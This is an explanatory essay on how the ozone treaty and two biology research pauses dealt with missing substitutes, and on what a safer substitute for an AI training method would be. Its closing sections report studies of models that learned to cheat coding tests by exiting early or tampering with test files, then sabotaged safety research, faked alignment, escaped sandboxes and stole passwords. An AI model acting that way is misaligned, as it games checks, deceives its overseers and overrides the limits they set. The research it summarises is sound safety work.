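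American and European producers knew of the same molecules, so that knowledge cannot explain why their governments disagreed. It might still have been necessary, since the American government might have hesitated without a known candidate, but it was not enough to persuade other governments. Benedick remembers governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union insisting that alternatives did not exist, cost too much or would not work. American officials had much the same technical information and took it as grounds for setting a deadline.

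Sunstein's argument also has trouble explaining Europe. Europeans get skin cancer too, so a British version of EPA's calculation would presumably have favoured cuts. Sunstein allows that European governments may have misjudged their own interests. His argument can then still hold, but it becomes an argument about what governments believed their interests were. Those beliefs depended on who informed them, and in Britain that was largely ICI.

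By 1990 the European Community wanted a firm timetable for ending CFC production. Sunstein, drawing on Maxwell and Weiner's study of Britain, writes that ICI had by then recognized the commercial opportunities in substitutes. Progress on substitutes may therefore have done more to change positions in Europe between 1987 and 1990 than in the United States before the treaty.

### A president and a rota

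The outcome in Montreal was uncertain until late in the negotiations. The Americans had proposed an eventual cut of 95% and the Europeans a freeze, and they compromised on a 50% cut.

A few months earlier, opponents of controls within the administration had nearly reversed the American position, and had tried to have Benedick dismissed as chief negotiator. They played down the danger and argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed them, and Reagan personally reaffirmed strong controls. Dugoua, summarizing Benedick's book about the negotiations, describes Reagan's decision as unexpected. Reagan had twice had skin cancers removed, and some people think this influenced him.

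That explanation is impossible to check, because Reagan also had the economists' study and the Senate's vote in front of him. American industry mattered too, mostly because, according to Benedick, it stayed "conspicuously aloof" from the campaign to weaken the treaty. Reagan therefore did not have to overrule the main companies to support the treaty.

The other change Benedick's book emphasizes was in who led the European Community's negotiating team. The Community's presidency rotates among its members, and when Britain's turn ended, Germany, Denmark and Belgium, which all favoured controls, led the team. The rotation had nothing to do with progress on substitutes, and the treaty might well have been weaker if the presidency had followed a different schedule.

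Benedick told the Senate committee that the 1987 targets were at first "beyond the reach of best-available technologies". As a diplomat, he had reason to stress diplomacy, and his statement overstates the difficulty of replacing propellants and plugging leaks. But it fits refrigerators and car air conditioners, given the state of HFC-134a development at the time.

### Making it costly to stay out

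The treaty also gave countries with little interest in ozone a reason to join. It restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, and threatened a ban on products made with CFCs, which could have covered circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. According to Dugoua, these measures discouraged free riding, where a country benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own, and leakage, where production moves to places without limits. DuPont had warned of leakage when it asked for as many countries as possible to take part.

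Barrett (1999) compares shared environmental problems to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's pursuit of self-interest leaves everyone worse off. Trade limits change the payoffs. In the invented case above, a country that refuses to cut a ton of pollution saves $6 and gives up $1 of benefit, leaving it $5 ahead. If it also loses $1 of trade with each treaty member, it will still stay out when there are three members, but it does better by joining when there are six or more. Once enough large economies have signed, the rest have reason to follow. Dugoua cites the economist Ulrich Wagner's argument that the trade measures helped bring about almost universal membership.

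The treaty's trade restrictions put pressure on countries to join, regardless of how good the substitutes were. A country without CFC factories could not protect its supply by refusing to sign, because members would stop selling to it. CFCs would become scarce there either way, but by joining it could at least keep trading with members. The pressure was weaker on a country that could make its own CFCs.

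Sunstein and Barrett differ over how much the trade measures mattered. Sunstein thinks the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma and that there was "no incentive to defect", though he agrees the sanctions encouraged compliance. Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and leakage. Sunstein is more persuasive about the United States, which had ample reason of its own to cut, and Barrett is more persuasive about the many poorer countries that did not.

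Early in the negotiations, an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of the world's CFCs. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, so some developing countries also had less to gain from the cuts. The 1987 treaty partly met the complaint by letting developing countries delay the cuts for ten years and increase their use up to a limit in the meantime.

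The fund that governments agreed on in London in 1990, later known as the Multilateral Fund, went further. Benedick calls it the first global environmental fund, and Sunstein puts its initial size at $400 million. Orszag and Dinan observe, about climate policy, that paying a country to make cuts makes the deal better for that country and worse for whoever pays. For ozone, the payers could easily afford it, since $400 million was about 0.02% of what EPA had expected the United States alone to gain from worldwide participation. Expensive substitutes would have required a larger fund, but the payers could have afforded that too.

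The fund came too late to explain why governments signed the treaty in 1987, but it helps explain why countries kept joining. More than 100 had ratified the treaty within six years of the start of negotiations in late 1986.

### Low costs and falling costs

Dugoua's main correction to the theory is that the costs of the cuts were "expected to be low", and that much of the work needed to lower them had still to be done. Writers who describe the Montreal Protocol as a case of cheap cooperation tend not to distinguish cuts that are already cheap from cuts that are expensive now but likely to become cheaper.

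A few years before the treaty, CFC controls would probably have seemed expensive to most people. Dugoua cites a 1983 estimate by Michael Shapiro and Ellen Warhit that just holding production to its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500% to 1,000%. By 1987 the first reductions looked cheap, but the cost of further cuts rose steeply, and nobody knew how far. That would explain why governments could agree to a 50% cut but not to a phase-out.

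To explain how the phase-out then became possible, Dugoua adds induced innovation to Barrett's theory. The 2021 working paper expresses the idea in a formula:

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ × (1 − r)^qₜ₋₁

Here c is the marginal cost, the cost of eliminating one more unit of emissions, and q is the number of units countries eliminated in the previous round. The learning rate, r, is between 0 and 1. The version accepted for publication in 2023 has no formula but makes the same assumption, that marginal costs are lower when countries eliminated more emissions in earlier periods.

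Suppose the marginal cost is 100, the learning rate is 5% per unit, and a treaty requires a cut of 10 units. The next round's marginal cost is then 100 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 60. Another 10 units would bring it to about 36. A government that values each unit cut at 70 would reject cuts at a cost of 100 and accept them at 60. If nobody makes the first cut, the cost stays at 100, so in this model governments that wait for cheaper substitutes before agreeing to any cuts would wait forever.

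The example doesn't explain why anyone would make the first cut when it costs 100 and is worth only 70. For CFCs, the explanation is that the first reductions cost less than later ones. The formula leaves this out because it has a single marginal cost for each round.

Dugoua then applies the model to the successive agreements. In 1987, the targets later set in London and Copenhagen offered large gains from cooperation, but their cost made agreement unlikely. After a few years of innovation, the same targets had become feasible. The rise in patents after 1987 supports this account, but the dates do not quite fit the model. Governments agreed to the phase-out in June 1990, when the treaty's first compulsory reduction beyond the freeze was still years away. CFC production had already fallen quickly, but Dugoua attributes this to recycling, efficiency and a few ready substitutes, and a firm learns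 little about making HFC-134a by plugging leaks. Most of the important research must have come from firms preparing for cuts they expected.

The expected benefits of a phase-out had also grown since the Ozone Trends Panel's report, and Benedick attributes the treaty's major revisions to the accumulating evidence of damage. Governments may have gone further because the cuts had become cheaper, because the danger looked worse, or both, but Dugoua's model covers only the cost.

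The learning rate is also an assumption, since Dugoua did not estimate it from the history of CFCs. If it were 1% per unit instead of 5%, the same first cut would lower the marginal cost only from 100 to about 90, and the government in the example would still refuse the second cut.

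## What happened where a substitute was missing or flawed?

Regulators usually gave a use more time when nothing could replace the chemical, but they rarely let it continue indefinitely. Americans with asthma could buy inhalers containing CFCs until the end of 2013, 18 years after industrial countries stopped making CFCs for nearly everything else. Other cases fit this pattern badly. In 1987, electronics firms had some of the worst prospects of any user for replacing CFCs, but they were among the first to stop using them. American fruit growers kept using another ozone-destroying chemical for years after experts had found ways to do without it.

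### Spray cans and the plan of 1980

A kilogram of CFC-12 does the same damage whether it escapes from a spray can or a refrigerator. The evidence against one use therefore applied equally to the others, but American regulators treated the uses very differently.

In the early 1970s American aerosol companies used about 200,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, roughly half the national total. Nobody had measured any ozone loss when Oregon banned CFC sprays, or when New York made companies label them. In 1975 a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger, and the national ban followed in March 1978. Pumps, roll-ons and cans filled with butane could already do the same job, and butane cost less than CFCs.

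In 1980, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, EPA proposed extending the CFC limits beyond aerosols, leading eventually to a complete ban. The scientific case had grown stronger since the agencies began work on sprays. In 1976 the Academy expected CFCs to destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, and by 1979 it expected 16%. If evidence alone had decided policy, the 1980 plan should have had a better chance than the spray ban, but it never became a rule.

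Substitutes may explain part of the difference, because they affected which side the companies that used CFCs took. A company like Johnson Wax could stop using CFC propellants and advertise the fact. A refrigerator manufacturer had nothing else to put in its machines, so it had good reason to join the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which DuPont helped to organize against the 1980 plan. Many users had broken with the producers in the fight over sprays, but in 1980 the main users and producers were on the same side.

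Several other things changed at the same time. Shoppers could choose a different spray can, but few people knew what was inside their refrigerator or how the factory had cleaned the circuit boards in their radio. Once CFC sprays were gone, many Americans thought the problem was solved, and the press lost interest. Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month after EPA published its plan, and his first head of the agency, Anne Gorsuch, did not pursue it. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut its estimates of ozone loss. Maxwell and Briscoe think public interest had faded so much that industry did not need a lobbying organization to prevent further rules.

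Any of these might have stopped the plan even if good substitutes had existed. Europe's record also suggests that cheap substitutes were not enough. Its companies could have used the same pumps and butane cans, but in 1980 the European Community required them only to cut their use of CFC propellants by 30% from the 1976 level by the end of 1981.

The spray ban itself offers a fairer comparison, because the president, the scientific evidence and public opinion were the same for the products it exempted as for those it banned. It exempted asthma inhalers and some sprays for maintaining aircraft and electronic equipment. These had no adequate replacement and were harder to give up than deodorants. Regulators were therefore willing to act before anyone had observed damage, but only where people could manage without CFCs.

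### Packaging and circuit boards

Makers of foam food packaging switched faster than any other large group of users. In April 1988, 15 companies that made products such as egg cartons and hamburger boxes promised to stop using CFCs by the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times reported that their replacement, HCFC-22, cost only slightly more and produced containers that looked almost identical.

McDonald's and other restaurant chains had also warned that they would stop buying packaging made with CFCs, and the head of the packaging industry's trade association said its members obviously did not want to lose those accounts. No law required the packaging companies to switch, but the risk of losing these customers gave them a reason to promise it, and a ready substitute made the promise easy to keep.

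The 15 companies in the agreement accounted for only about 2% of American CFC use, though an Environmental Defense Fund lawyer expected it to be "a very powerful precedent". An EPA spokesman said at the time that refrigeration would be the hardest use to replace. The packaging companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs, but in 1990 Congress banned most foam products made with HCFCs, with effect from the start of 1994, and the companies had to switch again to gases such as pentane and carbon dioxide.

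Electronics firms had no substitute comparable to HCFC-22. They used CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering because it dissolved the sticky residue of flux (the substance that helps solder bond to metal) without damaging the components. Neither the producers' new chemicals nor the other common solvents looked like a good replacement.

Many firms could not have switched from CFC-113 in 1987 even if they had found something better, because American military contracts specified it for cleaning and manufacturers of civilian products often followed the same standards. EPA, the armed forces and the electronics industry therefore developed a test of whether a circuit board was clean enough, so that a firm could use any cleaning method that passed.

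The firms then found their own solutions. Some washed their boards with water, or with solvents made from citrus fruit or wood. Others used a "no-clean" process, in which the flux leaves so little residue that the boards don't need washing. Northern Telecom, a Canadian telephone equipment maker, pledged in 1988 to give up CFC-113 within three years and did so on schedule. By its own account, it spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million, largely because it no longer had to buy or dispose of solvent. In 1989 it joined AT&T and other large firms in an association that shared such methods with anyone who wanted them.

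The electronics industry needed circuit boards that worked, and it could make them without CFC-113, which it had thought essential. CFC producers had little reason to look for a process that required no chemical, because they could not have sold it. Their research in 1987 therefore gave a far too pessimistic picture of the prospects for ending CFC-113 use in electronics.

The 1987 treaty set a single limit for the five CFCs it covered, weighted by the harm each did to ozone. A country could meet the limit by cutting sprays and foam while its electronics firms kept using CFC-113, so the treaty did not strictly require cuts in CFC-113 before a substitute was in sight. Countries lost that option only in 1990, when they agreed to end production. By then AT&T had a working alternative process and other large firms had promised to stop using CFC-113, though many smaller ones had not started to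 switch.

### Fire extinguishers and inhalers

Halons are a better example of a phase-out that came before replacement chemicals. These bromine-containing relatives of CFCs put out fires without damaging computers or aircraft. Their bromine destroys ozone about 40 times as effectively as chlorine. The treaty's experts on halons could not agree that a complete phase-out was possible, and at first proposed a 60% cut. Governments still ended halon production in industrial countries at the start of 1994, two years before they ended CFC production there.

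They could do so because people released most halon when there was no fire, either by accident or to test equipment and train staff. Parson explains that better management of the gas already in cylinders allowed production to stop long before new chemicals were fully commercial. Owners of essential systems could buy recycled halon from those who no longer needed it. In its anniversary briefing, *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, still lists aviation among the areas of fire protection without fully viable alternatives.

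The halon case is evidence against the claim that governments never act without a replacement chemical. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that they never act without a substitute of some kind, where saving and recycling also count as substitutes. Stockpiles gave halon users decades to find an alternative, but stockpiling would not have worked for a product that people consume as they use it.

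Asthma inhalers had no ready substitute for CFCs. A metered-dose inhaler uses a small burst of propellant to carry a drug into the lungs, so changing the propellant makes it a new medicine. Drug companies had to prove that the new propellant, HFC-134a, was safe to inhale every day for years, then redesign the valves and reformulate the drugs. They pooled their toxicity tests, as the CFC producers had done.

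Governments brought the end of CFC production in industrial countries forward to January 1996, but allowed exemptions for essential uses. To qualify, a use had to have no feasible alternative and be either necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society. Inhalers met both conditions. The first inhaler with an HFC propellant reached British patients in the mid-1990s, and American regulators approved one in August 1996.

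Regulators kept the exemption long after that because they wanted enough supply of the replacements, and some experience with them in patients, before withdrawing a drug that people depended on. Americans could buy CFC versions of albuterol, the most common asthma drug, until the end of 2008, 12 years after the first replacement won approval. The last two CFC inhalers left the American market at the end of 2013, more than 35 years after the 1978 spray ban exempted inhalers. Many patients ended up paying more, because patents protected the new inhalers and the cheap generic ones disappeared.

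Inhalers are the strongest evidence in the ozone record that restrictions wait for substitutes. But they used only a small fraction of the CFCs that the world had once produced, and the exemption for them did not stop governments from ending other uses. Drug companies also knew the exemption was temporary, so they had a reason to develop a new propellant even while they were allowed to use the old one.

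### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide was harder to eliminate than the CFCs, though experts thought most users could replace it. Farmers inject this gas into the soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, nearly 40% of the world total. Florida tomatoes and California strawberries accounted for about half of the US total.

In 1992 governments agreed that industrial countries would freeze production of methyl bromide from 1995, and they later agreed that those countries would stop by 2005. A committee of experts reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95% of uses. For the rest, and for farmers who could not switch in time, governments created a "critical use" exemption. EPA's *Methyl Bromide* gives its two conditions: losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption", and no technically and economically feasible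 alternative was available. This exemption was easier to obtain than the CFC exemption for inhalers, which required applicants to show that society needed the product.

The table shows the amounts, in tonnes, that governments approved. The figures come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), except those for 2025, which come from the decision on that year's exemption. Developing countries did not need exemptions until their own deadline in 2015.

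| Year | United States | Other industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 6,497 | Not yet required |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 1,634 | Not yet required |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 288 | Not yet required |
| 2014 | 442 | 41 | Not yet required |
| 2016 | 235 | 35 | 388 |
| 2018 | 0 | 35 | 210 |
| 2020 | 0 | 34 | 55 |
| 2022 | 0 | 34 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

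American exemptions for methyl bromide lasted 12 years, from 2005 to 2016, and developing countries' exemptions lasted nine, from 2015 to 2023. Canada's lasted longest. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* gave it a final exemption of 2.85 tonnes in 2025 for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to fruit growers. Canada promised not to ask again for 2026, so its exemptions will have covered 21 years. In June 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to the farming news item *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). Governments have never set a deadline for ending the use of methyl bromide to fumigate traded goods, which keeps out foreign pests. Farmers in some countries may also still be using old stocks.

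The best explanation for the delay is that the companies that made methyl bromide had no substitute to sell, so they would have lost the business in a phase-out. DuPont and ICI, by contrast, expected to sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Jonathan Banks, then co-chair of the expert committee, made this point in 1998. Methyl bromide producers had seats on the committee, and Parson reports that its leaders met the kind of obstruction they had expected from CFC producers but had not encountered.

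Users of methyl bromide also opposed the phase-out. American strawberry growers feared losing sales to China, which used very little of it and was becoming a major exporter. In 2003, when other countries resisted the American request for exemptions, the United States warned that a refusal would undermine the treaty's foundation. The following year, governments approved an American exemption of 9,553 tonnes for 2005, about 38% of what the country had used in 1991.

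American companies already held 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, according to EPA, which was more than the entire exemption for 2005. The Panel points out that private stocks are not always available to the farmers who need them, and that businesses need some reserves. Even so, it is hard to argue that farmers would have run out in 2005 without new production on that scale.

The growers' case had some basis. Alternatives that worked in one place could fail in another because soils, pests and local rules differed. Prince Edward Island, where Canada's last exemption applied, did not allow the main replacement fumigants because of concern about groundwater. Methyl iodide, which worked in much the same way as methyl bromide, won American approval in 2007, but its manufacturer withdrew it in 2012 after protests about its toxicity. Although the experts found that alternatives existed for 95% of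 uses, some farmers might still have lost money by switching.

Developing countries had replaced 91.5% of their controlled uses by their 2015 deadline. The Panel credits this largely to projects financed by the treaty's fund, other governments and the countries themselves. These countries had ten more years of other people's experience to draw on, but they also had help with the cost, which left fewer users with a reason to resist.

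The methyl bromide case therefore weakens the idea that a substitute is enough to bring about a phase-out. A substitute that others own or that benefits a competitor can leave existing producers and users as opposed as before. Yet restrictions eventually succeeded without the producers' support. In November 2026, governments cut the committee's regular reports to one every two years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

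### When the replacement does damage too

For other uses, chemical replacements were found quickly, but HCFCs still harmed ozone and HFCs warmed the climate. Regulators knew from the start that HCFCs harmed ozone and accepted them so that CFCs could be phased out sooner.

That made HCFCs a temporary substitute, but governments were slow to decide when to end their use. In 1990 they adopted only a non-binding aim of ending it by 2040. In 1992 they set a binding deadline of 2030 for industrial countries. In 2007 they brought the main phase-out forward to 2020 for industrial countries and 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. Micronesia, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, had started the campaign for the 2007 change because HCFCs are also greenhouse gases.

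Many users of HCFCs then moved to HFCs. Over a century, HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide, far less than the nearly 11,000 times for CFC-12. But HFC use kept rising, and by 2016 the world's consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this mainly to the replacement of CFCs and HCFCs and the growing number of cooling appliances.

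After seven years of negotiations, governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 to bring HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. HFCs were the first group of chemicals covered by the treaty that do not destroy ozone. The Kigali Amendment requires industrial countries to cut their HFC production and consumption by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80%, and a smaller group, including India, has until 2047 to cut theirs by 85%. No country has to stop completely, which leaves some room for uses with no good alternative. The Secretariat says that in 2016 substitutes existed for many but not all uses of HFCs.

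The European Union had acted earlier, before carmakers had a replacement in production. In 2006 it decided that new types of car would have to stop using HFC-134a from 2011. Engineers were already testing carbon dioxide and another HFC, but carmakers mostly chose a third refrigerant, HFO-1234yf, which DuPont and Honeywell developed after the decision. Early supplies were so short that regulators let carmakers keep HFC-134a until the end of 2012. Much as in 1987, candidates were known before the rule was made, and the product came after it. HFO-1234yf has its own drawback, because it breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water.

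By 18 November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. India and the other countries with the latest schedule do not start their freeze until 2028. At a meeting in Kigali in November, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries give up HCFCs and HFCs, although $335 million of that was left over from earlier years.

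They also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making HCFC-22. Instruments in the atmosphere detect more of it than countries report, and nobody has fully explained the gap. Inhaler makers are changing their propellant for the second time. The Secretariat calls inhalers a particular challenge because any new propellant must meet strict safety standards.

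Zaelke and Osho (2026), in *Climate action whose time is here*, see the successive agreements as evidence of the treaty's strength. They quote Mostafa Tolba, the former head of UNEP, who in 2006 described Montreal to one of them as a "start and strengthen" agreement. They campaign for faster cuts in HFCs and want governments to follow the treaty's example, but the history supports them on this point. Governments could accept an imperfect substitute because they had a way to restrict it later. The delay still did damage, because equipment filled with HCFCs and HFCs keeps leaking for years after a country stops buying new gas.

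### Two pauses in biology

Every ozone case involved products that people were already buying. Biologists, by contrast, have twice considered giving up experiments before any industry depended on them.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers had recently learned to put such DNA into bacteria, where it would multiply. The first kind of experiment would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The second would put DNA from viruses, including some that cause cancer in animals, into bacteria. Nobody had shown that these experiments were dangerous, but Berg's group worried that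 the bacteria used, *E. coli*, which live in the human gut, might spread.

No laboratory is known to have broken the pause, which lasted about seven months. Scientists gave up experiments that some of them badly wanted to do, and nothing replaced those experiments at first. But the pause was narrow. The scientists who called for it asked only for caution with a third kind of work, which put animal DNA into bacteria. Biologists had plenty of other research to do, and a researcher who waited lost little if everyone else was waiting too.

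The pause ended at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 attendees, mainly scientists, agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but they still ruled out the most dangerous ones. Researchers would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

A weakened strain was a substitute in the ordinary sense, a safer way to do the same experiment. Nobody at Asilomar yet had a strain that met the standard for the riskier work, though several people expected to make one quickly. Roy Curtiss and colleagues at the University of Alabama in Birmingham had one ready in 1976. It needed nutrients it could not get in the gut, and bile salts killed it. The scientists had stopped without a substitute, but expecting one helped persuade them to start again.

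The other case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. In every known organism, proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would have these reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. The scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

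Some of the signatories had something to lose. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and abandoned the project. Others gave up a distant possibility, since the group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. There were no companies selling mirror bacteria or customers who needed them.

Nothing has replaced the goal of building a mirror cell, which would have been a remarkable way to study how life works. Part of the practical benefit is still available, because chemists can make many mirror-image molecules without a living cell. These molecules could make long-lasting drugs, since the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. The group did not ask anyone to stop that work. Scientists still disagree about how far to restrict the steps between these molecules and a mirror cell, such as making a mirror-image ribosome,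 the part of a cell that builds proteins.

The scientists who wrote in 2024 decided the solution that ended the 1974 pause would not make mirror bacteria safe enough. Even if the bacteria depended on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, much as Curtiss's strain did, they might evolve a way round that weakness, or someone might remove it on purpose.

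## What would count as a substitute for an AI training method?

A substitute would be another way of producing a model that does the same work without the same fault. Developers already have a simple option for one well-studied fault, in which a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also becomes misaligned in other ways. They can often prevent the other misalignment by changing a line of the instructions used in training, though the model still cheats. Researchers have proposed much larger changes to training, but most have had little testing, and one that looked very promising on small models did little for a larger one.

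### How developers train a model

A language model contains billions of numbers called parameters, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. To predict text well, the model has to imitate the people and characters who appear in it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) describes the assistant that users talk to as one of these characters, which later training refines. Some developers follow pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on selected documents.

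Post-training turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some scores come from people, such as users who click a thumbs-up button. Others come from automatic checks, such as whether the model's code passes a set of tests. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

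Misalignment can enter at each stage. The pretraining text includes many stories about machines that deceive or rebel, and a model playing the part of an AI may imitate them. People may score flattery higher than honest answers. An automatic test may pass code that doesn't work, so the model learns to satisfy the test instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

Even a model that scores well for good reasons may behave badly in situations unlike its training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives an example in *An Alien Mind*. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values they had been taught.

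### Readiness and penalty

The four levels of readiness also apply to training methods, with small changes. A method is known once someone has described it or tried it on a small model. It is tested once researchers have shown, on models and tasks close to those in real use, that it reduces misalignment and leaves the model able to do its job. It is commercial when a developer can apply it to its largest models at an affordable cost, and drop-in if the developer can use it without changing the rest of the training process.

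A safer method may also carry a penalty, which AI researchers often call a safety tax. There are two simple ways to measure it:

performance penalty = score with the usual method − score with the safer method, for the same amount of computing

cost penalty = computing the safer method needs ÷ computing the usual method needs, for the same score

A substitute's higher price matters less when it is a small part of the total, as with the refrigerant in a refrigerator. Similarly, if a safer training method doubles the computing needed for a stage that uses 1% of the total, the whole model needs only 1% more, but if it doubles the computing needed for pretraining, the developer may need a second data centre.

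### The cheating study

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks would also misbehave elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the design at the UK government's AI Security Institute and described it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

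The Anthropic team used coding exercises from the company's real training and left them open to three cheats. The model could end the program before the tests ran, return an object that counted as equal to any correct answer, or tamper with a file that controlled the testing. The researchers told the model about the cheats, either in its instructions or by first training it on invented articles about them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model whenever the tests passed.

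The team then ran six tests for wider misalignment. In one, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that could detect its misalignment, and it has the material to blackmail someone into stopping the project. In another, it works as a trading assistant and will gain influence if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, so it has a reason to invent a violation.

The model that had learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. Anthropic's explanation is that a person who cheats may well be malicious in other ways, so training that reinforces cheating may also reinforce other malicious traits in the assistant's character.

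If so, the effect should shrink when cheating no longer implies malice. The researchers tested this by adding a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns the part of a bully in a school play.

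This remedy is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had introduced it a month earlier for a simpler kind of training, in which a model copies examples. In four such settings, it reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the intended skills.

### Does the result hold for other models?

Other researchers have reproduced the cheating more reliably than the misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026) provide the clearest support in *Shallow Beliefs*, a study at the safety group Redwood Research. They trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so a model could pass them only by cheating. In five training runs without the remedy, the models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned. In five runs with it, the models also cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned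 to cheat.

Golechha and colleagues had less success with four open models. All four learned to cheat when told how, but the worst averaged only about 15% on the misalignment tests, and results varied from run to run. When the researchers tried the remedy on the smallest model, some of the highest misalignment scores came from runs that used it.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found almost no wider misalignment. They let two large open models discover cheats for themselves in a varied set of coding tasks. One of the models often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, yet both scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests. The exception was some failures on one test, which Kimi K2.5 had already shown before training. Instructions calling cheating evil, which the researchers hoped would make the misalignment worse, made no difference.

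| Study | Models | Wider misalignment after learning to cheat | Effect of the changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Strong | Largely prevented it |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) | Inconsistent | Unclear |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Clear | Close to models that never cheated |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS (120 billion) | Almost none | Only the opposite instruction tried |

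Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the choice of model matters, and perhaps the invented articles too, which may teach a model to treat cheating as a single bad trait. Their own training may also have been too weak. Together, the studies suggest that cheating can lead to wider misalignment but does not always.

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a larger experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's largest, on 80 real training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated security tests, the model escaped its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It had never made such an unauthorized attack before this training. But it appeared well behaved when there was no obvious score to win, and the researchers found no sign that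 it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. This misalignment is narrower than the misalignment reported in 2025, but almost as dangerous.

### Why the remedy is close to a drop-in

A developer can adopt inoculation prompting by adding a sentence or two to the training instructions, without changing the data, the scoring or the computers. Anthropic already uses it in Claude's production training as a backstop against undetected cheating, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. So for this one fault, a nearly drop-in substitute is already in commercial use.

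Like HCFC-22 in foam food packaging, inoculation prompting is easy to adopt but removes only part of the harm, because the model still cheats. Customers don't want code that only appears to work, so developers have a commercial reason to stop the cheating as well.

The remedy also requires developers to know what they are trying to prevent. Jose's *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026) reports that more complex traits need more specific prompts. A developer with only a general idea of the danger may do no better with this method than with others.

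Developers also can't easily give the model the same idea in advance. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning, which would have suggested to developers that the method worked. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

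The most direct solution is to remove the opportunities to cheat. Jose and Stastny closed every known loophole in their 103 problems, and models trained on that version did not learn to cheat. Large developers use far more tasks. Qi and colleagues write that the industry "lacks a general solution" and expect the problem to get harder as models become more capable. In 2026 Anthropic paused some high-risk training environments for several weeks while it built better monitoring, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

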